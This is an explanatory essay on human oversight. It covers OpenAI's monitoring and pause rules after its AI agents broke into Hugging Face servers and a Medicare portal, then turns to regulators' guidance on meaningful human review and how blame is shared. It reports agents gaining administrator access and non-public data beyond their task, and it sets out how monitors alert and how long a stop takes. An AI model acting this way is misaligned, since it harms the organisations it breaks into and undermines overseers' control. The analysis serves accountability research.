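OpenAI has since given responders clearer authority. Its monitoring system pages staff at any hour if it detects something severe, such as agents crossing a critical security boundary, and those staff may end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

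Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert. Software inspects the model's activity continuously and passes possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern being detected. In August the monitoring requirement covered all training by trial and error and all tests that involved tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face incident. Monitoring increases the computing power needed for this work by an estimated 20%.

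The biggest change is in who has to justify what. On 27 June the test continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. Under the new rule, staff need a reason to let it continue, and uncertainty is enough to require a pause. The responders in June had confirmed that the activity was real, so they could not have called the alert false and would have had to pause the test. (This assumes that the rule covers alerts from ordinary security tools like the one in June. OpenAI describes it in connection with monitoring of the models' reasoning.)

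日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that by November OpenAI could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. If staff use all the time the targets allow, the delay between a concern and a stop, in minutes, is

$$30 + 30 + \frac{35}{60} \approx 60.6$$

The technical stop takes about 1% of that hour, and the rest goes to issuing the alert and deciding what to do. The agents took just under 13 hours to go from their first foothold at Hugging Face to administrator-level access across several of its server clusters. A one-hour response would have been fast enough to prevent most of that, but it would be too slow for an agent that can do serious harm in minutes. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI has removed the delay for one such case, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached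 the internet.

OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI improved the monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the incident is a poor test of whether it would catch the next one. An alert also achieves little if people respond to it as they did on 27 June.

The rule could weaken with use. If nine alerts in ten are false but staff can't prove it within half an hour, most pauses will interrupt research unnecessarily. The research teams, who are among the people OpenAI pages, will then have a reason to declare alerts false quickly. OpenAI could check for this by having someone outside those teams re-examine a random sample of the alerts that staff dismissed. Stating whose view prevails when security staff want a pause and researchers do not would also help.

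In its August plan, OpenAI promises to clarify who may make decisions that still have no clear owner. These include pausing or terminating activity, isolating systems, coordinating notices to affected organisations and approving a restart. The company is also working on a way to end tests automatically if paged staff do not respond within a short time.

The largest pauses were company-wide decisions. OpenAI suspended trial-and-error training of its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and kept its biggest planned training run on hold for longer. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, told reporters that staff could not proceed with their work until it met the new requirements, however long that took. Neither Help Net Security nor Business Today identifies who made the decision.

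### How the Medicare notice travelled

Nobody noticed the agent breaking into the Medicare portal at the time, so nobody could have stopped it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released on 23 November. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent obtained public and non-public data from a portal for Medicare statistics between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States).

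OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old training and test runs after the Hugging Face incident, and its security team had documented it by 12 August. On 10 September the team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The team wrote that the review had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records or personal information.

| Stage | Dates (Australian time) | Time taken |
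|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's record of it | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| From the record to the email | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email to someone reading it | 10 to 11 September | 35½ hours |
| From reading it to taking the portal offline | 11 to 15 September | About 4 days |
| From the email to informing the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

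OpenAI sent the email to an inbox where members of the public could report security flaws, and Services Australia checked it once a day. Staff read the message on a Friday afternoon, began to verify the flaw on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday. Executives agreed to take the portal offline that evening, so the agency had people with authority to act, and they used it the same day. But the portal had stayed open for more than five days after the warning arrived.

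The inbox OpenAI chose affected how the agency treated the message. Someone who reports a flaw is asking for a repair, so it makes sense to check first that the flaw exists. But OpenAI was also reporting that its own model had already used the flaw to get in, and that was a matter for senior officials from the start. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had treated the breach as a technical matter, according to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak*. He accepted that OpenAI should have contacted officials directly.

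OpenAI already had such contacts. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, says Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September. Marles said Altman did not mention the breach. OpenAI has not said publicly whether Altman knew of it by then.

Services Australia made a similar mistake by rating the incident "low" in impact. The rating was defensible as a judgement about the data, but it also influenced who heard about the incident. Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, planned to brief the minister's office at a regular catch-up two days after the agency confirmed the flaw. When someone from that office asked on 19 September whether the agency had involved Australia's AI Safety Institute, McDonald replied that it had not, because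 it had first focused on verifying and containing the problem. The institute learned of the breach that day.

McDonald also wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. Keeping a flaw quiet until it is fixed is normal in computer security, but the portal had already been offline for three days when he wrote. The messages also show that the minister's office was concerned about what OpenAI might announce. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach later in September.

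(Bot Mutiny reports that Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September. The released messages describe several discussions between them on 19 September, so the later date probably refers to a scheduled call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco.)

### Why OpenAI waited

OpenAI had shown that it could notify others promptly. It told the developer of its compromised software about the flaw within a day, and informed Hugging Face on the day it connected the two investigations. It had a practical reason to contact both, since it needed the developer's help with a repair and Hugging Face's help in working out what had happened, whereas it needed nothing from Services Australia.

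According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI explained that it had planned to finish investigating before it gave the agencies a full account, and accepted that it should have told them earlier what it had found so far. OpenAI has not named anyone who decided to wait, and perhaps no one did. If nobody is responsible for notifying outsiders, a notice can go unsent for weeks without anyone deciding to withhold it.

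The company knew about this gap. Its plan to clarify who coordinates notices to affected organisations appeared on 26 August, two weeks after its security team documented the Medicare breach and 15 days before the company emailed Services Australia. Under the governance framework from May, staff were also supposed to consider whether outside contact was advisable after an incident, even where no law required it, but the framework set no deadline for voluntary contact.

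### The new reporting rules

On 16 September, six days after that email, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. "Misalignment" here means behaviour that goes against a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* explains that any employee may flag a possible incident. Senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether it needs further investigation, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

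This gives staff a known reporting line, which might have helped the team that noticed the agents' behaviour in May. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward incidents within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. These targets do not promise a reply to the employee who raised the incident, which Robodebt's officers lacked.

Complex incidents, including those where OpenAI may need to notify an outside organisation, have no fixed timetable for reporting. The Medicare breach would probably have been one of them. The incidents with the greatest consequences for other people could therefore take the longest to be reported. OpenAI has a reasonable argument for taking longer over the public report, because an early account may be wrong or reveal an unrepaired flaw. That argument doesn't apply to a private warning to the affected organisation, which can act on incomplete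 information that is corrected later.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Kwon apologised at the inquiry on 6 October and said OpenAI had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information". The company would now notify affected parties immediately and keep them updated. It was also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches. To make the promise reliable, OpenAI could authorise a named person to send the first notice without waiting for the investigation to finish or for an executive to approve it.

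The Indian Express reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, like OpenAI, have disclosed incidents months after they happened. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches. The Australian government has set up a taskforce on the Medicare breach and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. A legal deadline would limit how long a company could wait to report, but the agency that receives the notice would still need someone to read it the same day and to know which other officials to tell.

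## A regulator's guide, and a role description worked through

An organisation can settle who reads a warning and who acts on it before anything goes wrong, by writing both into the overseer's role description. The Dutch privacy regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has published a guide that helps with this. The draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), went out for consultation in March 2025. The final version followed on 23 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

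The regulator wrote the guide for organisations that want to keep their decisions outside Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions that software makes alone. Its press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), presents the final version as practical help. Two legal questions remain open: what counts as a decision, and when a decision affects someone significantly.

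The draft has chapters on people, technology and design, process, and governance. Each topic ends with questions for the organisation, such as how easy reviewers find it to go against the algorithm. The regulator stresses that this is not a checklist, because not every question suits every process. Answering them all therefore doesn't prove that an organisation complies, but it can help the organisation find weaknesses in its arrangement.

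### Authority and the obstacles to using it

The regulator distinguishes between being allowed to overrule an algorithm and actually doing so when necessary, because a reviewer with formal authority may still face obstacles in practice. In one of its examples, a manager receives an automatic email flagging an employee for underperformance. The manager immediately sees that the alert concerns the wrong employee, but has never been told how to change anything in the system. The manager mainly lacks knowledge, which a short training session or a phone number to call could provide.

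An organisation's culture can also be an obstacle. Reviewers may not feel free to disagree in a strict hierarchy, or where managers punish mistakes harshly. The regulator cites the Polish employment offices, where discouragement began in training. One counsellor recalled that a trainer, who had helped to design the profiling tool, warned staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it".

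The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wants reviewers not to be punished for mistakes, but also says that incorrect decisions may have consequences for them. Both are possible only if the organisation distinguishes correction from punishment. For example, a reviewer who misreads a file could receive feedback and be checked more closely for a while, without losing pay or a contract. The organisation should write down what counts as correction and what counts as punishment, because reviewers who have to guess will probably assume they will be punished.

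A reviewer's authority also has less effect if she comes in late. If software labels a pupil a "slacker" and a teacher then checks the label, the software has largely made the decision already. A teacher who receives several pieces of information and draws her own conclusion has more influence, even if her formal powers are the same.

### Workload, support, training and monitoring

The regulator sets no minimum time per case, because the right amount depends on the decision. It suggests that designers run through the process several times with reviewers, using invented data if necessary, to see how long the reviewers need. It also warns against daily targets. Its most extreme example is Ben Wagner's research on people who moderated content for a large social network and typically had a few seconds for each item. Wagner concluded that the company employed them partly to suggest a human influence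 that hardly existed.

The draft's guidance on support covers a confidential adviser, colleagues whom a reviewer can ask for help, and arrangements in which several people share a decision. These help with the strain of making hard decisions quickly. They don't establish who will decide a case when the reviewer lacks the authority, or how long she may have to wait. ISO/IEC 38507 requires that she know who will decide, but neither document sets a time limit.

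Training should cover how often the algorithm is wrong, which inputs matter most and which groups it flags more often. Trainers should not present it as infallible or encourage reviewers to favour the organisation's interests, such as keeping customers. They should tell reviewers explicitly that they can reject an output without negative consequences, and where to take concerns. The draft cites an Austrian ruling that an organisation must train its staff not to accept an algorithm's results uncritically.

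The regulator accepts the override rate only as a starting point for monitoring. It also suggests planting errors, which it calls "mystery shopping", and mixing randomly chosen people in with those the algorithm has flagged. Monitoring can make reviewers less willing to disagree, so it matters how managers explain it. The reporting line also has a purpose beyond the individual case. In the draft, the regulator wants organisations to be able to change the algorithm when reviewers report a pattern, for instance that it flags too many people with a certain level of education.

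### What respondents criticised

In the regulator's anonymised summary of the responses, *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), several respondents asked how to avoid making the reviewer responsible for the whole process. Some warned that errors often result from broader choices, and that a reviewer's involvement can make a system look legitimate while making it harder to hold anyone to account. The draft already said that responsibility should not rest with the reviewer alone, but it gave little detail on who else should be responsible.

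Some of the respondents' suggestions would fill that gap. One respondent wanted organisations to write down the steps a reviewer can take when she doubts the algorithm or its output. Another wanted larger organisations to name a senior person responsible for the whole process, and to train managers as well as reviewers. Respondents also proposed a way for reviewers to record disagreement, so that an outside supervisor can reconstruct how a decision came about. Such records could have helped Uber in Amsterdam.

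A more fundamental objection was that meaningful review is impossible if nobody can explain the algorithm to the reviewer. This seems too strong, because a reviewer can still notice when an output contradicts the file, for instance when software treats an empty address field as suspicious although the person has a protected address. But she can't judge whether an unexplained pattern is sound, so she will miss errors that leave no trace in the file.

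Others asked about the guide's legal status. The guide cannot change the GDPR, but it shows how the regulator interprets the regulation, and the regulator soon used the guide.

### How Dutch public bodies measure up

About two weeks after publishing the final guide, the regulator applied it to the Dutch tax administration, which uses more than 100 tools to select cases for extra attention. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025) reports that, according to the administration, more than three-quarters of the tools had human intervention after the selection. Nearly 15% had none, and for a small number the administration did not know. Some selections may not need a reviewer, because they don't affect anyone significantly.

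The regulator did not accept the three-quarters figure as sufficient. It told the administration to examine whether the intervention was meaningful, which requires an employee who can overrule the algorithm and does so when needed. It added that time pressure or an unclear system could still make a decision count as solely automated. The draft guide says to record what the human does in a data protection impact assessment, but the administration had carried out that assessment for fewer than 10% of the tools. The regulator asked for a plan by 1 December 2025.

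The research firms Pro Facto and Hooghiemstra en Partners studied a wider group of public bodies. Their report, *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues, 2025), draws on 36 complete survey responses from 86 organisations and on group interviews with 11. The researchers call the survey findings indicative because so few organisations replied. They did not check how the tools worked in practice.

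Almost all the organisations interviewed took human intervention for granted. One interviewee said that it can amount to initialling a document, in which case the computer still decides. Another organisation used to have staff follow fixed steps after the software selected a case, but now deliberately gives them room to decide. A third now recruits reviewers with more education so that they will think more critically.

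Some organisations told Drouen and colleagues that if an employee has no room to decide, automating the step can be fairer and less prone to error. That is a reasonable argument against adding a reviewer for appearances. But an organisation that automates the step on those grounds can't claim that a human made the decision, and it needs one of the exceptions in Article 22 if the outcome significantly affects someone.

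### A role description for a benefits reviewer

The draft guide contains questions about the reviewer's role but no sample wording. Suppose a benefits office has software that recommends refusing or reducing 240 claims a day, and a reviewer must decide each claim before the recommendation affects the claimant. The names and figures in the example role description are invented.

| Part of the role | Wording |
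|---|---|
| Decisions taken alone | The reviewer may accept, change or reject any recommendation that affects up to €500 a month. She may correct data, telephone the claimant and hold a case while she waits for information. |
| Cases referred | She refers every larger amount, and any case in which the rules conflict, with a proposed decision. If she knows the claimant, she passes the case to another reviewer. |
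| Decider and deputy | Anna Visser decides. Pieter Bakker decides if she is absent or has not opened the case by noon the next day. |
| Time limit | The decider answers within two working days, or on the same day if the claimant can't pay for food or rent. |
| If no answer comes | The reviewer's proposal becomes the decision, and the office records the missed deadline. |
| Record kept | The reviewer enters her own view before she sees the recommendation, and then her decision. She gives reasons for every disagreement and for a random sample of agreements. |
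| Reporting line | She reports suspected faults in the software to the head of quality control, who did not buy or build it and can suspend its use. |
| Reply owed | Within five working days, the head of quality control tells her whether he agrees, what the office will do and who decided. If he does not, she can take the report to the director. |
| Protection | An override made in good faith does not count against her pay, appraisal or contract, even if it proves wrong. She acts in good faith if she has read the file, given her real reasons and has no personal interest. |

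The reviewer refers every large claim, even when she agrees with the software, because the decision might count as solely automated if nobody with authority has looked at the claim.

The default matters most when the decider is overloaded. If the software's recommendation took effect after two days, a decider's inaction could settle a case without a decision by any human with authority. If the case simply stayed open, a new claimant could go without money for weeks. Adopting the reviewer's proposal gives the decision to someone who has read the file. This default risks an expensive mistake, and Robodebt showed how much harm an office can do by recovering money later, so the office may prefer a different default for very large claims.

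Under the protection clause, an override is judged by how the reviewer reached it, in line with the research on accountability. The clause does not protect careless overrides, so that managers can still act against someone who rejects recommendations without opening the file.

Permission to call the claimant needs some limits. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens points out that people may find a request for more information burdensome, and that privacy law restricts what an organisation may collect. The reviewer should know when a call is useful and when the file already contains the answer.

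### Whether the role fits the working day

A role description is of little use if nobody has time to carry it out. If the reviewer needs 12 minutes for each of the 240 cases, the daily work takes

$$240 \times 12 = 2{,}880 \text{ minutes} = 48 \text{ hours}$$

If each person can do six hours of casework a day, the office needs eight reviewers. If they refer 5% of cases to Visser, she receives 12 a day. At 30 minutes each, these take her six hours, which is a full day of casework.

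Suppose she is a department head with only two hours a day to spare. She can decide four cases a day, which leaves eight undecided. Without a default, 160 cases would be waiting after 20 working days, and a claimant who joined the end of the queue would wait another 40 working days. Under the default in the role description, the reviewer's proposal would take effect in those eight cases. That can cover an unexpected absence, but if the office used it to make up for a permanent shortage of time, reviewers would be deciding two-thirds of the cases that the office thought they should not decide alone.

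The office has several ways to make the numbers fit:

- It can appoint three deciders with two hours each.
- It can raise the €500 limit until reviewers refer only four cases a day, or one in 60.
- It can cut the time for each referral to ten minutes, although this is less than the reviewer spends on an easier case.

The ten-minute option may be more reasonable than it looks, because the reviewer has already prepared the file and proposed a decision. Supervisors at Allegheny's hotline spent about six and a half minutes on each report that a screener had prepared. At that speed, 12 referrals would take 78 minutes. But Allegheny's supervisors decided every report, while Visser gets the large and difficult ones, so the office should time some real referrals before relying on the lower figure.

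Eight reviewers is also too few once the other duties are included. Suppose reviewers disagree with 24 recommendations a day and the office samples 12 agreements. Writing reasons for each of these 36 cases, at five minutes a case, adds three hours. Having a second reviewer reread 12 cases without seeing the software's output, to estimate how often it is wrong, adds another 2.4 hours. The total is 53.4 hours a day, which requires nine reviewers. If 15% of staff are on leave or ill on an average day, the office has to employ 11.

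If each review took 5.2 minutes, as the Polish interviews did, the original 240 cases would need four reviewers instead of eight. A manager with a budget for four may therefore get reviews like the Polish interviews, even if the role description gives reviewers full authority.

### Four-eyes review

Four-eyes review means that two people must look at a decision before it takes effect. The office could apply it to every refusal, but a second full reading would take another 48 hours of work a day. The office would also have to decide what happens when the two reviewers disagree, which affects the results more than the number of reviewers does.

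Suppose 24 of the 240 recommendations are wrong. Each reviewer spots a wrong one 60% of the time and overturns a correct one 5% of the time. If the two judge independently, the average daily results are as follows.

| Rule | Wrong recommendations overturned (of 24) | Correct recommendations overturned (of 216) |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 14 | 11 |
| Either of two reviewers can overturn | 20 | 21 |
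| Both must agree to overturn | 9 | Fewer than 1 |

Requiring two people to agree to an override would suit an office that mainly fears wrong payments, but it would correct fewer wrong refusals than a single reviewer does, at twice the cost. An office that mainly wants to protect claimants should instead require two people to agree to a refusal, so that either can stop it. The EU rule on facial recognition similarly requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

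To keep the two judgements independent, the second reviewer should record a judgement before seeing the first reviewer's, and should not depend on the first reviewer for promotion. Two reviewers who don't understand the system can easily make the same mistake, and one official interviewed by Drouen and colleagues thought that four-eyes review is meaningless unless reviewers have a very high level of knowledge.

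A more selective version would suit this office. Two reviewers could independently read the few refusals that would leave someone without any income, and one could read the rest. If 12 cases a day need a second reader, the extra reading takes 2.4 hours.

### Institutionalised distrust

Four-eyes review adds a second reviewer because the first may be wrong. Johann Laux's *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023) applies this idea to the whole oversight arrangement. Laux starts from evidence that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives, and turns to democratic theory for a remedy. Democracies limit officials' terms, divide their powers and let courts review what they do, rather than relying on them to be wise and honest.

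Laux draws six principles from this tradition: justification, periodic mandates, collective decisions, limited competence for each institution, justiciability together with accountability, and transparency. "Justiciability" means that someone can challenge a decision before a court or similar body. The benefits reviewer's role already reflects several of these principles, since she gives reasons, her authority has a limit, and someone outside her line of management deals with faults. But the role has no fixed term and gives the claimant no way to contest her decision, so the office would have to provide an appeal separately.

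Laux also distinguishes constitutive oversight, which is part of making a decision, from corrective oversight, which fixes a decision already made. The benefits reviewer's oversight is constitutive because no claim is refused until she refuses it. If the software refused claims and she reviewed complaints afterwards, her oversight would be corrective, and she would never see the claims of people who did not complain. Constitutive review costs more, but it gives every claimant a review.

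Distrust can also go too far. An office that required a justification, a second signature and an audit only for overrides would probably discourage overrides even more than the Polish ministry did. Fixed terms also remove experienced people, and experience seems to have helped Allegheny's staff recognise reports with misleading scores.

### Effective challenge in US banks

Extra reviewers and better incentives will not repair a faulty model. US bank regulators use the term "effective challenge" for expert criticism of the model itself. They introduced it in 2011 in guidance known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other regulators on 17 April 2026, replaced SR 11-7 and kept the idea.

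Under the new text, the people who challenge a model need enough expertise to criticise it, enough independence to be objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". The last condition requires more than the reporting line in ISO/IEC 38507, because an expert who can only write a memo does not meet it. The lawyers who advised against Robodebt had the expertise but could not change the scheme.

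The guidance has much less force than its wording suggests, because it says supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law that result from poor management of models. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI, which they describe as new and rapidly changing, so banks must work out their own controls for those systems. It also excludes software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.

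The Federal Reserve now puts more weight on how rigorous a review is than on where the reviewers sit in the organisation. This avoids treating a separate department as proof of independence. But the guidance still warns of conflicting incentives between a model's developers and its validators, and checking whether the two groups are separate is one of the easiest ways for an outsider to look for such conflicts.

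For the benefits office, effective challenge means that the head of quality control needs access to someone who understands the software, and enough standing to have it changed. If the reviewers report 30 cases in which the software misread the same kind of payslip, an expert can look for the cause and estimate how many earlier claims it affected. The guidance also recommends keeping a record of recommendations, responses and exceptions, which would show whether anybody acted on the reviewers' reports.

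### Who takes the blame

Giving a reviewer more authority can also give her more of the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish compared operators who take the blame for a machine to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. She argued that public accounts of these accidents concentrated on the operators' mistakes and gave too little attention to how the automated systems had shaped what the operators could see and do.

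Later experiments suggest that people do not always blame the human. Awad, Levine and colleagues, in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), asked participants about hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. When only the human or only the machine made an error, participants blamed the one that made it more heavily. When both made errors, they blamed the machine less. This supports Elish's concern mainly for cases where the human also did something wrong. A reviewer who misses a faulty output is in that position, even if she had only a few minutes to check it.

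Blame can also shift from people to the AI. In Hohenstein and Jung's *AI as a Moral Crumple Zone* (2020), pairs of people exchanged messages using replies suggested by AI. When a conversation went badly, participants assigned some of the responsibility to the AI and less to the other person. An official could similarly shift blame to software by telling a claimant that the computer refused her. Both experiments measured the opinions of people with nothing at stake, so they are weak evidence about what employers, courts or inquiries will do.

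Reviewers should still answer for some of their decisions. Sterz and colleagues' conditions for moral responsibility (causal power, knowledge and self-control) give a fairer way to divide responsibility between reviewers and their managers. The benefits reviewer is at fault if she had 12 minutes, a readable file and full authority, and refused a claim without opening the file. If she had five minutes because the office employed half the reviewers it needed, the manager who set the budget should answer for much of the result.

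The office can record this division of responsibility before anything goes wrong. The reviewer answers for how she handled her cases, Visser for the cases referred to her, and the head of quality control for his response to reported faults. The director answers for the choice of software and the number of staff. When a claimant has been wrongly refused, the office should correct the decision and apologise in its own name, without first establishing which employee was at fault.
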